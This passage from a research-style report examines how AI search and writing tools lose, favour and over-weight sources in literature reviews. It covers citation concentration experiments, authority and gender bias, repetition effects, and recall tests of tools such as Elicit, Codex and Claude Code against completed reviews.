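Random loss can still change a conclusion when there are few studies. One of the schizophrenia meta-analyses compared how often patients on newer and older drugs left their trials early. It included one published trial, with 60 patients, and four grey ones, with 179. The published trial suggested that 31% fewer patients left on the newer drugs, but its interval ran from 65% fewer to 37% more, so that trial alone could not settle whether the newer drugs did better. Adding the grey trials left the estimate at 31% and narrowed the interval to between 6% and 49% fewer.

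The reason a study is missing is the best clue to which kind of loss has occurred. A company that wants to sell a drug has a motive to hold back unfavorable results. Academics often don't publish because they run out of time, whatever they found. About half of conference abstracts never become full papers, yet in the set of 41 meta-analyses, results in conference abstracts and full publications differed by only 2%, well within chance.

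Fields probably differ for related reasons. In the 60 meta-analyses, published trials in obstetrics and gynaecology were 34% more favourable than grey ones, a difference too large to put down to chance. In psychiatry, published trials were 61% more favourable, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true difference could have been zero. Commercial pressure isn't the whole explanation, since adding FDA data to the reviews of drugs approved in 2001 and 2002 raised estimated effects as often as it lowered them. Schmucker and colleagues doubt that a reviewer can tell in advance whether adding unpublished and grey studies will change a result.

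An AI search could lose evidence randomly or selectively. A scanned report without a text layer is unreadable whether or not school meals worked, so losing it is closer to random loss. Following citations is more likely to cause selective loss, because in Greenberg's network a paper's findings strongly affected whether anyone cited it. Losses can also be selective without anybody preferring one answer. If school meals raise attendance most in poor districts, and only local agencies evaluate them there, a search that misses agency reports will underestimate the benefit.

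### Averages and maps

All of these comparisons test whether an average treatment effect changes. Many reviews address other questions, such as where a disease is common or which places have been studied, and missing a small share of the documents can leave large gaps in the answers.

*Systematic reviews of epidemiology in diabetes* tested what reviewers gain by searching beyond the two main medical databases, MEDLINE and Embase. The extra searches found no additional articles in English, but they found 23 in Spanish and Portuguese in LILACS, a database of Latin American health research. Judging by their translated titles, all 23 reported studies done in Latin America.

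Those 23 articles might hardly change a worldwide average. But without them, a reviewer mapping diabetes by country would lose evidence from a single region, and the map would be wrong there even if the articles' results matched those from everywhere else. The formula for the shift in an average would then give a value near zero, because it doesn't measure which places have no data.

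## Experiments on which papers language models choose to cite

In experiments, language models pick the same papers again and again when choosing references, so the papers that a search finds but a model leaves out are not a random selection. Models from competing companies also pick largely the same papers, even when they have no information about who wrote a paper or how often it has been cited.

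### Eleven models and 120 papers

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a model's own preferences from everything else that affects citations. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation (training a small AI model to imitate a larger one), each with between 50 and 500 citations. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, reassigned the years at random, and hid the venues and citation counts.

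Each prompt gave a model 30 of the papers, chosen at random, and asked for a short review or position piece citing at most ten of them. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each answered 120 prompts. The models rarely invented a reference, and the team removed those cases before the analysis.

The baseline is indifferent choice, meaning a simulated selector that picks the same number of papers at random from the same 30. A paper then has a 30 in 120 chance of appearing in a prompt and a 10 in 30 chance of being picked if it appears:

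(30/120) × (10/30) = 10/120

The chance that it goes uncited in all 120 prompts is therefore

(1 − 10/120)¹²⁰ ≈ 0.00003

Across 120 papers, this gives an expected 0.004 uncited papers, so even one would be surprising. The real models left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although a typical paper appeared in about 30 prompts. The table shows seven of the eleven models.

| Selector | Citations going to the top tenth | Papers never cited |
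|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.4% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 2 |
| Indifferent choice | 15.6% | 0 |

The top tenth is the 12 most-cited papers. If the models chose at random, the top 12 would still get more than 10% of the citations, because some papers would be cited more often by chance. With about 1,200 citations in total, they would average about 16 each. The models cited their top 12 between 23 and 30 times each, so some of these papers were cited nearly every time they appeared.

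### A preference the models share

Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how much more or less often than chance each model cited each paper. The average correlation between two models' preferences was about 0.7. Correlations were only a little higher between models from the same company (0.77 to 0.83) than between models from different companies (0.63 to 0.70). In 19% of cases, all eleven models omitted a paper offered in the prompt. This would happen about 1% of the time if the models had chosen at random.

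The models tended to favour papers about the core method or its theory and to neglect applications. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" was among the most favoured papers, and a paper on detecting objects in 3D was among the most neglected. That could be sensible for a short general review, but a reader who wanted to know where people have used the technique would get a poor answer.

The preference depends more on the abstract's meaning than on its wording. When the team moved titles and abstracts to different records, GPT-5 mini's preferences moved with the text. They also barely changed when other models paraphrased all 120 papers. This rules out simple matching of familiar phrases, but a model could still recognise a paper from its ideas and have learned its reputation in training.

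A later stage of the experiment gives some support to that explanation. Over eleven further rounds, eight of the models also chose among papers that models had written in earlier rounds, which could not have been in any model's training data. Each model still chose some of these papers more often than others, but the correlation between models was only 0.20, compared with 0.68 for the real papers. Generated papers may differ from real ones in other ways, so this isn't proof, and Alemohammad and colleagues leave the question open.

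As generated papers filled the pool, the models cited the average real paper 63% of the times it appeared, up from 33%, partly because it competed with fewer papers of the kind the models preferred. But real papers had become so rare in the pool that their share of all citations fell to 15.6%.

### Why mixing models helps so little

Using several models might seem an easy way to get more varied references. It works only to the extent that their preferences differ. If L models have equally strong preferences, each with a shared part and an independent part, an equal mix leaves

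excess remaining = shared part + (independent part ÷ L)

Here, the excess is how much more the reference lists overlap than they would if the models had no preference among papers. A correlation of 0.7 between models means that they share roughly 70% of this excess. Mixing eleven models should therefore leave about 73% of it (0.70 + 0.30/11), and the measured figure was 72%.

Alemohammad and colleagues also searched for the best possible mix of models. It used only the three least concentrated of the eleven and still left 55% of the average model's excess. The best single model left 60%, so most of the improvement came from avoiding the worst models and little came from combining models.

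### The experts and the ten-paper limit

To check whether any competent reader would choose the same papers, the team gave 53 of the prompts to eight experts in the field. The experts' 12 most-cited papers received 18.9% of their citations, against 18.7% under indifferent choice. (This baseline is higher than for the full set of prompts because luck matters more with fewer prompts.) The experts left two papers uncited, close to the 1.6 expected. On the same prompts, the models' top 12 received 24.5% to 31.9% of their citations, and the models left 8 to 26 papers uncited. The models had to write a review while the experts only had to pick papers, but the models' citations were still much more concentrated than chance would predict when they were asked only for a list.

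This comparison is much less reliable than the results for the models, because one expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts. Someone who picked papers hastily would look the same in these statistics as someone with no fixed favourites. The result didn't change when the team left this person out, but only 12 prompts remained. The team estimated that any preference the experts shared was at most 7.5% as strong as the average model's. That limit applies to these experts' choices, and more careful experts might have agreed more.

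The excess concentration also depends heavily on the limit of ten citations. In pilot runs without the limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no excess concentration. A tool that finds 30 papers and can cite nearly all of them would probably show little of this effect, whereas one that finds several hundred and cites 40 has to choose which to include.

All 120 papers came from one technical topic and none was obscure, so the experiment can't show how models treat an uncited agency report or a thesis in Portuguese. It does show that models cite papers unevenly even when every paper is equally visible, so better retrieval alone may not fix the gaps.

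### Putting names and journals back

Most real tools work with records that show the authors and the journal. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) kept the content of papers fixed and changed only these signs of authority. Across eight models, 39.2% of the recommendations changed, and the changes tended to favour more prestigious papers. The venue mattered more than the authors' institution. The most susceptible model was 2.83 times as susceptible as the least.

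The models in that test didn't have the full text. Having it might have reduced their reliance on prestige, but might not have removed it. Human reviewers in the experiment with Vernon Smith's name had the whole manuscript and were still far more favorable to the version with the laureate's name on it.

Authors' names can affect which papers a model cites even when the names carry no prestige. In *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026), four models chose references for 660 papers from lists in which the author names were clearly male or clearly female. GPT-4o favoured male names whenever the list was unbalanced. Three of the four models favoured male names when men were the majority in lists of 30 or more, but they showed no similar preference for women when women were the majority. No model had a detectable preference when the list was evenly split.

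Alemohammad and colleagues found a smaller effect. The invented names and years explained about 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, and most of that came from the surnames, which were assigned at random.

### References from memory

In other experiments, the model gets no list of papers to choose from. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest as many references as each paper had. About 43% of the 274,951 references it suggested matched a real publication.

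Roughly 90% of those real publications were in the most-cited tenth of their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' actual references. The gap remained when the team compared these publications with only the most-cited of the actual references. GPT-4o also suggested 29% of the real publications for more than one paper. The group's earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025), had also found that language models prefer highly cited work more strongly than people do.

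In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The median real reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the median paper in these fields had 50 to 100. Between 77% and 92% of the real references were open access, compared with 50% to 55% of the literature as a whole.

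These gaps exaggerate the bias. The researchers prompted the models for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" work, which effectively means famous papers. Human reference lists are also full of famous papers, because a paper with 500 citations appears in 100 times as many lists as a paper with five. The comparison by Algaba and colleagues is fairer because it uses real reference lists. The open-access figure has a similar weakness, since one of the four fields was AI, where free preprints are common. Still, all ten models were far above the baseline.

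Newer models may invent fewer references but still favor famous work at least as much. In Naser's audit, GPT-4o mini invented 45.3% of its references and GPT-5 mini invented 11.4%. From GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, the median citation count rose from 743 to 1,036 and the open-access share rose from 77.5% to 91.8%.

One safeguard Naser suggests, keeping only titles that three or more models name, could make this worse. Of those titles, 95.6% matched a real publication, compared with 16.5% of the titles that only one model named. The safeguard would remove most invented titles, but it would also remove any real paper that only one model named, and those are probably the less famous ones.

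The likely cause is how often a paper appears in the training text. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, checked 100 references that GPT-4.1 had produced on 20 topics in computer science. Of these, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 matched no real paper. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75), with a turning point at about 90 citations. Above about 1,200 citations, the model reproduced the details almost word for word. The sample is small and citations are only a proxy for how often a title appears online, but the pattern fits the larger experiments.

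*Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the other studies. The team asked models for 50 important papers in each of four areas of AI, and the suggestions averaged fewer citations than the papers on a human-made list. But the team had built that list partly by sorting papers by citations, so almost any other selection would have averaged fewer citations. They also write in the abstract that the models favour highly cited papers, which is hard to reconcile with their results.

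### Recalling a paper and choosing one

Asking a model to name references from memory tests what it learned in training, whereas asking it to choose from a list tests what it does with papers it is given. A model working from memory would have almost no chance of naming the 1994 evaluation of school meals in a Brazilian state, which has no citations and hardly any presence online. If a search tool retrieved the evaluation, however, the model could cite it even if it was not in the training data.

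Tests in which a model cites papers from memory probably overstate the bias of a tool that searches. Tests that give the model a fixed list of papers leave out the losses that occur earlier, when a search fails to find relevant papers. Neither kind of test estimates the total loss in a real review.

Memory can still affect a tool that searches, since the model writes the queries and may look for titles from its training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, studied a task closer to real writing. They took 1,746 papers from leading conferences on language processing and removed each sentence that contained a citation. Six models then had to write a replacement based on the surrounding sentences, citing as many real papers as the original sentence did.

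The models' references had up to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose, and the gap was widest for references cited to support a claim. For contrasting citations, where an author disagrees with earlier work or presents it as a rival, the models chose papers that were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the humans' choices, and two models chose less-cited papers than the humans did.

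The models' citations also disagreed with earlier work less often, which adds to apparent consensus. About 19% of the human citations were contrasting, compared with 11% to 17% of the models'. Where a human had written a contrasting citation, the models wrote a supporting one instead in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases.

Some of these changes are just wrong guesses, because a model can't know from two neighbouring sentences that the author meant to criticise someone. But five of the six models also wrote more supporting citations, whereas we would expect fewer of them and more neutral mentions if the models were only guessing. The friendlier tone was essentially unchanged when one of the models, GPT-5.1, had live web search, so better retrieval doesn't seem to solve the problem.

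The models did better than the human authors in one respect, because they cited less work from the authors' own circle. Work by the authors or their direct collaborators made up between 7% and 10% of the human citations, but at most 1.6% of any model's. A model can therefore bring in work from outside that circle, even if that work is usually well known elsewhere.

### How models weigh repeated documents

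Once a model has its sources, it has to decide how much each one adds. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a standard formula for k sources whose errors are equally variable, follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ with one another:

equivalent number of independent sources = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, five reports are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth less than two.

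Early experiments examined what makes a single document persuasive to language models. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) found that models relied too heavily on how closely a text matched the question. Many stylistic changes that influence people had no effect on the models or made the text less convincing to them. In *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024), repeating a piece of evidence made little difference to three models but made three others, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, more likely to accept it.

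*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested how repetition affects models' answers, using 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents. Four models first answered from memory and then received documents that opposed their answer. Depending on the model, the answer changed in 63% to 68% of cases when the documents were different and in 70% to 77% when they were paraphrases of a single document.

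In the same data, paraphrases changed answers more often than different documents did, but when an answer changed, it took an average of 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 different documents. The second paraphrase should have counted for almost nothing, but it often seems to have changed the answer.

Asking a model which source persuaded it is an unreliable check. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the four models, correctly named its most influential document for only 26% of questions. Documents near the start of the prompt also had more influence than later ones, so the order in which a search tool lists its results could affect the model's conclusion.

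### Source type and shared origins

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, with each fact attributed to a fictional source. The models generally preferred government bodies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals or social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

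If this preference for official sources carries over to literature reviews, models would favor an agency report that the search had found over a blog post, whatever the quality of either. Whether it carries over is very uncertain, because the facts tested were simple details such as birth dates and the models had nothing else to judge them by. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could also reverse the preference.

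A tool could tell the model which documents share an origin, but this doesn't always help. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), an experiment with news reports, Llama 3.2 and phi4 ignored a note explaining that several reports came from one source. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note when it was correct, but a false note made it reject true stories. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that even an unconfirmed claim about a message's origin changed how much weight models gave the message. Most models in that study were somewhat sensitive to whether sources were dependent, so the main problem is that models discount dependent sources unreliably.

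Removing copies before the model reads them worked better for Llama 3.2, which then accepted fewer of the copied false claims. But its acceptance rate for true claims also fell by 10 percentage points, because repetition had made it more likely to accept those too. Copies are also hard to find, and a detector based on similar wording missed every article that a language model had rewritten.

Repetition among research papers, like those in Greenberg's muscle disease network, is probably even harder to detect, because the papers have different authors and wording.

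## AI searches measured against completed reviews

Researchers can test an AI search by giving it the question behind a finished review and counting how many of the review's documents it finds. In most independent tests, it finds fewer than half. Both the models and their access to sources limit the results. In one 2026 test, signing in to a university library raised an agent's total from 15 articles to 79.

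These tests include losses during the search itself, but they can't count documents that the original review missed too.

### The Spanish plume test

The Spanish plume is a weather pattern in which warm, dry air lies above a moist layer. It is linked to severe storms in western Europe. In 2025 the meteorologist David Schultz and two coauthors published a review of how scientists use the term. It drew on 102 articles from 1968 to 2023 that contain the exact phrase "Spanish plume". Eighteen discuss the plume substantially and 84 mention it only in passing.

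In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five AI tools to find the same articles. The prompt named the sources the review had searched and asked for as many articles as possible, with evidence that each contained the phrase. Two of the tools, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can use its browser. The other three are chat assistants in their deep research modes.

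| Tool | Model | Articles found, of 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 |
| Claude, web version | Claude Opus 5 | 7 |
| At least one of the five | | 57 |

None of the tools named any of the other 45 articles. Gemini may have found some of them, because it reported 35 articles but named only 16, and the team counted only named articles.

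An exact phrase makes an unusually clear reference set, because an article either contains it or doesn't. Finding the whole set is a demanding test, though, and few reviewers need every article that mentions their topic in a single sentence. An ordinary reader would therefore care more about the results for the 18 substantial articles, of which the best tool found 12 and the worst found four.

### The effect of a library login

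The five searches ran under different conditions, so Al Kalbani and colleagues ran a second test to isolate the effect of access. They gave Codex and Claude Code the same prompt twice, first with cleared cookies and no library session, then after signing in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions. Signing in raised Codex's count from 42 articles to 82 and Claude Code's from 15 to 79. Most of the gain came from journals on Wiley's platform, which holds 62 of the 102 articles. Codex's count there rose from 21 to 53, and Claude Code's from 12 to 53.

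The login opened paywalled articles and also got the agents past websites that had been blocking them, so the test can't separate the two effects. Blocking clearly mattered. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free a year after publication, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, and without a login Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles. Codex, which the website didn't block, found eight.

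Each agent ran once per condition, so small differences could be due to chance, but a rise from 15 to 79 almost certainly isn't. The logged-in figures, 80% and 77%, are the fairer comparison with a researcher, who would normally have access to a library's subscriptions. Many people who use deep research tools don't have that access. Even those who do may be unable to share it with a chat assistant, because these assistants search through their makers' own systems.

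### The "missing middle"

In a 2026 article in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, Poe and Dryer described a "missing middle" in AI-written reviews. The reviews cited a few classics from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster of papers from 2023 onwards, with little in between. Poe and Dryer blamed publishers' paywalls.

The Spanish plume results partly fit this description. Together the five tools found 21 of the 27 articles published from 2020 onwards (78%), 34 of the 71 from 1995 to 2019 (48%), and two of the four from before 1995. The tools clearly covered recent work better, but four articles are too few to show that coverage improves again for the classics. Still, the two pre-1995 articles they found were the 1968 paper that first described the mechanism and the 1986 paper that popularised the name, as Poe and Dryer would have expected.

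Much of the gap in the middle comes from one journal, *Weather*, which published 35 of the 102 articles. The tools found only 13 of them. Wiley's website provides the text of *Weather* articles from before about 2005 only as scanned images, so no search could match the phrase inside them. The tools found two of the 11 *Weather* articles from that period, compared with seven of the 11 from other journals. One of those they missed was a 1998 study of storms over the United Kingdom, one of only four articles in the set specifically about the plume.

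After the login, the age gap nearly closed for Codex, which found 72% of the articles from before 2000 and 74% of those from 2020 onwards. Claude Code still found only 39% of the older articles, compared with 93% of the recent ones. Paywalls and blocked sites therefore explain most of the gap for Codex but less of it for Claude Code.

### The same tools with every paper supplied

To remove the need for searching, Al Kalbani and colleagues then gave the PDFs of all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM (a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads) and asked each tool to record how every article used the term.

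All three tools recognised the 18 substantial articles. But Codex also misclassified 66 of the 84 passing mentions as substantial (79%), NotebookLM 65 (77%) and Claude Code 34 (40%). Codex therefore counted 84 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in depth, while the human reviewers counted 18. Distinguishing a mention from a discussion takes judgement, and the study treated every departure from the reviewers' classification as an error. But disagreements over borderline cases are unlikely to explain why Codex's count was more than four times as high.

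A tool that mistakes a mention for a study makes a literature look larger and more unanimous than it is. It would count as evidence the many papers in Greenberg's muscle disease citation network that contain no data.

The three tools then each wrote a synthesis of the literature on ten set themes. They were instructed not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it, but NotebookLM still wrote that there was "absolute consensus" on one point. Two experts scored the texts without knowing which tool had written which. One noted that all three tools used unusually confident language on the theme of agreement. Because that theme called for areas of agreement, the tools were probably more likely to report some. The experts gave the same quality score only 24% of the time, but both objected to the overconfidence.

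One synthesis also described the plume as a warm, moist layer. Several of the 102 articles contain the same mistake, although the air is dry in the original 1968 definition. A reader who checked the claim against its sources would have found real articles supporting it.

The tools dropped sources at the writing stage as well.

| Tool | Articles cited, of 102 | Substantial articles cited, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
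| Claude Code | 79 | 18 |
| NotebookLM | 41 | 16 |
| Codex | 27 | 13 |

Claude Code covered all 18 substantial articles, largely because it cited most of what it had. Codex was more selective, and the articles it dropped were mostly recent. It cited all four articles specifically about the plume. Of the rest, it cited seven of the eight from before 2020 but only two of the six from later years. Codex had favoured recent articles when searching without a login, so a review could miss older articles during the search and then leave out newer ones during the writing.

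### Elicit and four medical reviews

Elicit is a commercial research assistant with a mode for systematic reviews. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested it in February and March 2025 on four recent reviews, which together included 195 publications. Elicit took a research question, picked the 500 most relevant papers from the Semantic Scholar index, and screened them against criteria the researchers had matched to the original review.

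| Review | Elicit's recall | Eligible publications only Elicit found |
|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping in young people | 27.6% | 2 |
| Cost-effectiveness of physical activity programmes | 25.5% | 1 |
| Drugs to widen blood vessels in fertility treatment | 69.2% | 4 |
| Breast reconstruction after mastectomy | 35.6% | 4 |
| Average | 39.5% | |

The original reviews averaged 94.5% on the same measure. Lau and Golder cite a standard of at least 90% for systematic review searches, and Elicit fell far below it in every case. Elicit did best on the fertility review, whose question named a specific kind of drug and patient, and worst on the two broad public health questions.

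Lau and Golder checked whether each publication that Elicit failed to retrieve was in Semantic Scholar, so it is possible to follow all 195 through the process:

| Stage | Lost | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the four reviews | | 195 |
| Not in the index | 15 | 180 |
| In the index but not among the 500 candidates | 76 | 104 |
| Rejected in screening | 34 | 70 |

Of the 91 publications that never reached the candidate list, 76 were in the index, so a larger index would have helped little. Paywalls don't explain most of the loss either, since 51 of those 76 were free to read. The survival rates at the three stages were 92%, 58% and 67%. The last two are close to the invented figures for a peripheral source in the earlier table of survival chances, although human reviewers had found all of these publications.

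The limit of 500 candidates probably doesn't explain why Elicit missed papers, since the vaping review screened only 381 records and found 56 eligible ones. Elicit's 500 candidates included 25 of those 56. The human search used a specialised database of systematic reviews, which was what the question called for. Choosing the right database is part of searching well, and Elicit had only one available.

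Screening was also erratic. In the physical activity review, Elicit accepted nine papers published before 2015 despite an instruction to exclude them. It also retrieved the same article twice, rejecting one copy with a score of 4.1 and accepting the other with a score of 4.8.

Two of the comparisons with human searchers need correcting. The first is the 94.5% recall for the human searches. Lau and Golder's reference set consisted of everything the reviews included plus the 11 eligible publications that only Elicit found. Only those 11 could be counted as misses for the reviews, and studies that both searches missed did not lower the recall of either. The true recall of the human searches is unknown, and must be below 94.5% if any such studies exist.

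The second is precision, which averaged 41.8% for Elicit and 7.55% for the original reviews. Elicit's figure covers the papers left after its automatic screening, while the reviews' figure covers the records people had to screen. Before screening, Elicit's four lists of 500 held 2,000 candidates, of which 115, or about 6%, were known to be eligible, so its search was no more precise than the human ones. Elicit saved time by having software do the screening, which wrongly excluded a third of the relevant papers in those lists.

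### Pooled recall figures

Two reviews have pooled tests of this kind. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reports an average recall of 13%. That average comes from only three studies, with results from 4% to 32%. All three were published before mid-January 2025, so they tested much older chatbots. Clark and colleagues also found that many of the studies in their review had weak designs. In some, the researchers already knew the right answers or had adjusted their prompts to get the best results, which would tend to make the tools look better than they were.

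The second figure is a median of 17%, from a continuously updated review for a US government health research agency. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) presented the review's results for 18 studies of 22 search tools, based on a latest search in October 2025. Recall ranged from 0% to 97% and precision from 0% to 94%. With a spread that wide, the median is a poor guide to any particular tool. The results are better evidence that performance depends heavily on the tool and the task, and that nobody should assume good recall without a test.

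### Surveys of AI research

Medical reviews define eligibility strictly, so a tool that misses a study has usually made a mistake. Computer science surveys leave the choice of papers more to the author's taste. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven deep research agents the topics of 72 highly cited surveys about language models. The surveys had sorted 3,815 papers into categories, an average of 53 per survey, and *TaxoBench* counted how many of those papers each agent found.

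The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the target papers, or about 11 per survey. Gemini found 15.2%, Grok 12.8%, and the other four less than 7% each. In 119 of the 504 runs, the agent found the survey it was being tested on, whose reference list contained the target papers.

Recall was low partly because the lists were short. o3's precision of 29% suggests that it listed about 40 papers per topic, so even a perfect list of that length would have left out about a quarter of the survey's papers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that peripheral papers dominated the results, but a paper missing from one survey may be as relevant as those it includes, so it is unclear how many of o3's other papers were bad choices. In the test by Sahu and colleagues, a language model judged only about half of the papers in human bibliographies to be relevant to the topic. A recall of 21% therefore shows that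 the agents and the experts chose very different papers, but not that the agents missed 79% of the important ones.

In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) counted pieces of knowledge instead of papers. They built trees of linked facts from Wikipedia, generated 144 research questions from them, and checked how much of each tree a report covered. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score of the 16 agents, at 57%, and o3 Deep Research scored 49%.

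o3 covered about half of the expected content in one test and found a fifth of the expected papers in the other. The subjects and scoring differ too much for an exact comparison, but it makes sense that the content score is higher, since any of several papers can supply the same fact. The content score is more useful to a reader who wants an overview of a field, and the paper score to one who needs every study. *DRBench Pro* doesn't test for anything that Wikipedia doesn't cover, which rules out most peripheral sources.

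### Where a claim of 95% recall comes from

The highest figure for a current product comes from its maker, Elicit, which states on its website that a single semantic search retrieves 95% of the studies included in the final review, based on 888 Cochrane reviews. A later copy of the page repeats the figure but omits the number of reviews.

*Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Tang, Cappelleri and other employees of Pfizer and Elicit, describes a method that produced the same figure. Tang and colleagues used each review's title as a query and counted how many of the review's included studies the search returned. Their result contradicts Lau and Golder's 39.5% less than it appears to, for several reasons.

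Lau and Golder's figure covers searching and screening together, while the 95% covers only searching. At the search stage alone, Elicit retrieved 104 of Lau and Golder's 195 publications, or 53%. For the two Cochrane reviews among their four, it retrieved 56 of 89, or 63%.

Tang and colleagues scored only studies with a working DOI. This is a practical way to match records, but it excludes many agency reports, theses and old trials from the reference set, so a tool could miss all of these and still score 100%.

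They also averaged over reviews, so a review with four studies counted as much as one with 64. Suppose a tool finds everything in nine reviews of four studies each, and half of the studies in a tenth review of 64. Its average recall is 95%, but it has found only 68 of the 100 studies. Nothing suggests that the real data were this lopsided, but the example shows how far average recall can differ from the share of all studies found. Lau and Golder's average also gives every review equal weight.

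The number of results probably matters most. The abstract doesn't state how many results per query Tang and colleagues counted. Elicit now lets users gather up to 40,000 papers for a review, whereas the version that Lau and Golder tested stopped at 500. Elicit's own tests illustrate the effect of the cut-off. In *Evaluating Elicit's Paper Search*, Elicit ran 5,486 biomedical questions for which experts had listed papers sufficient for an answer, about ten per question on average:

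| Results counted | Elicit | OpenAlex keyword search | Google Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.0% | 28.6% | 28.7% |
| 20 | 48.3% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
| 50 | 60.3% | 47.4% | 40.6% |
| 100 | 67.0% | 55.7% | 45.8% |
| 200 | 70.8% | 63.0% | 50.2% |

The same search can therefore have a recall of 39% or 71%, depending on how far down the list someone reads. Elicit chose which system to compare itself with and has an interest in the result, but it published its data and code. It also notes that the experts listed enough papers to give an answer, not every relevant paper. All of those papers came from PubMed, so this test also contains no grey literature.

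Readers can easily mistake screening figures for search figures. In 2025 Elicit reported that its systematic review tool kept 94% of relevant papers, but that test only measured screening of papers that somebody had already collected. Tang and colleagues report higher screening rates, with 96.9% of relevant papers kept at the abstract stage and 99.5% at the full-text stage. Multiplied by the 95% for searching, these rates would leave a reviewer with about 92% of the relevant studies, compared with 36% in Lau and Golder's test.

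Elicit has changed since early 2025, and some of the improvement is probably real. A recall of 95% is believable for clinical trials with a DOI, when the question is as specific as the title of a Cochrane review and the list of results is long. It would be a mistake to expect the same recall from a 40-reference report on a broad policy question. Elicit recommends running keyword searches as well, because semantic search is harder to explain and repeat.

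### Studies that the published reviews had missed

AI searches also find eligible studies that careful human reviewers missed. Lau and Golder sent the extra studies Elicit found to the reviews' authors and, with their help, judged 11 eligible.

Most of the extra items were peripheral to the usual medical channels. None of the four extra fertility trials was in MEDLINE or Embase. Of the two extra items on vaping, one was a report and the other wasn't in any database the reviewers had searched. The extra physical activity study came from a transport journal. It was in one of the reviewers' databases, but their filter for economic studies had removed it. An index that mixes all disciplines helps in cases like these because reviewers don't have to guess where a relevant study might have appeared.

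Elicit's gain of 11 studies is small beside the 125 included publications it missed or rejected, so the results support using it to supplement a conventional search, not replace it. It is not known whether the 11 studies would have changed any conclusions, and Lau and Golder suggest testing this in future work.

Other systems have produced similar results. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a search for trials of first treatments for advanced bowel cancer. The system found 22 of the 29 trials in a published analysis, plus 17 other eligible trials. Some of those 17 may be newer than the published analysis rather than overlooked by it. The seven trials the system missed were all absent from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, so gaps in the index explain all the misses, unlike with Elicit.

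*AutoSynthesis* (2026) presents a system that carries out a whole meta-analysis. The system included five of the seven studies in a human-made meta-analysis. Its search missed one of the other two, and it couldn't get the full text of the second. It also included three studies that the human team had not, one of which appeared after the team's search. The paper reports recall of six out of seven, using a more lenient count. With only seven studies, each one changes recall by 14 percentage points.

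Combining search tools doesn't guarantee complete results. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026) tested PubMed, ChatGPT-5, Elicit and two other AI search tools on four cardiology topics, requesting about ten articles per query. Together, the five tools found 33 of the 59 references used in human reviews of the same topics. They also returned 283 articles that were not in those reviews, though these articles were not necessarily eligible for inclusion. The median citation count was 130 for articles from ChatGPT-5 and 31 for those from PubMed, so ChatGPT-5 was less likely to return obscure work, at least in lists this short.

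### How far newer models change the results

Most published recall figures describe systems that their makers have since replaced. In an April 2023 test by Bernard and colleagues, Elicit found three of the 17 studies in one review. Lau and Golder compared this with their own results from two years later, in which Elicit found between 24% and 67% of the studies in four cases, calculated the same way. Elicit may have improved, or the difference could be due to which reviews the researchers chose.

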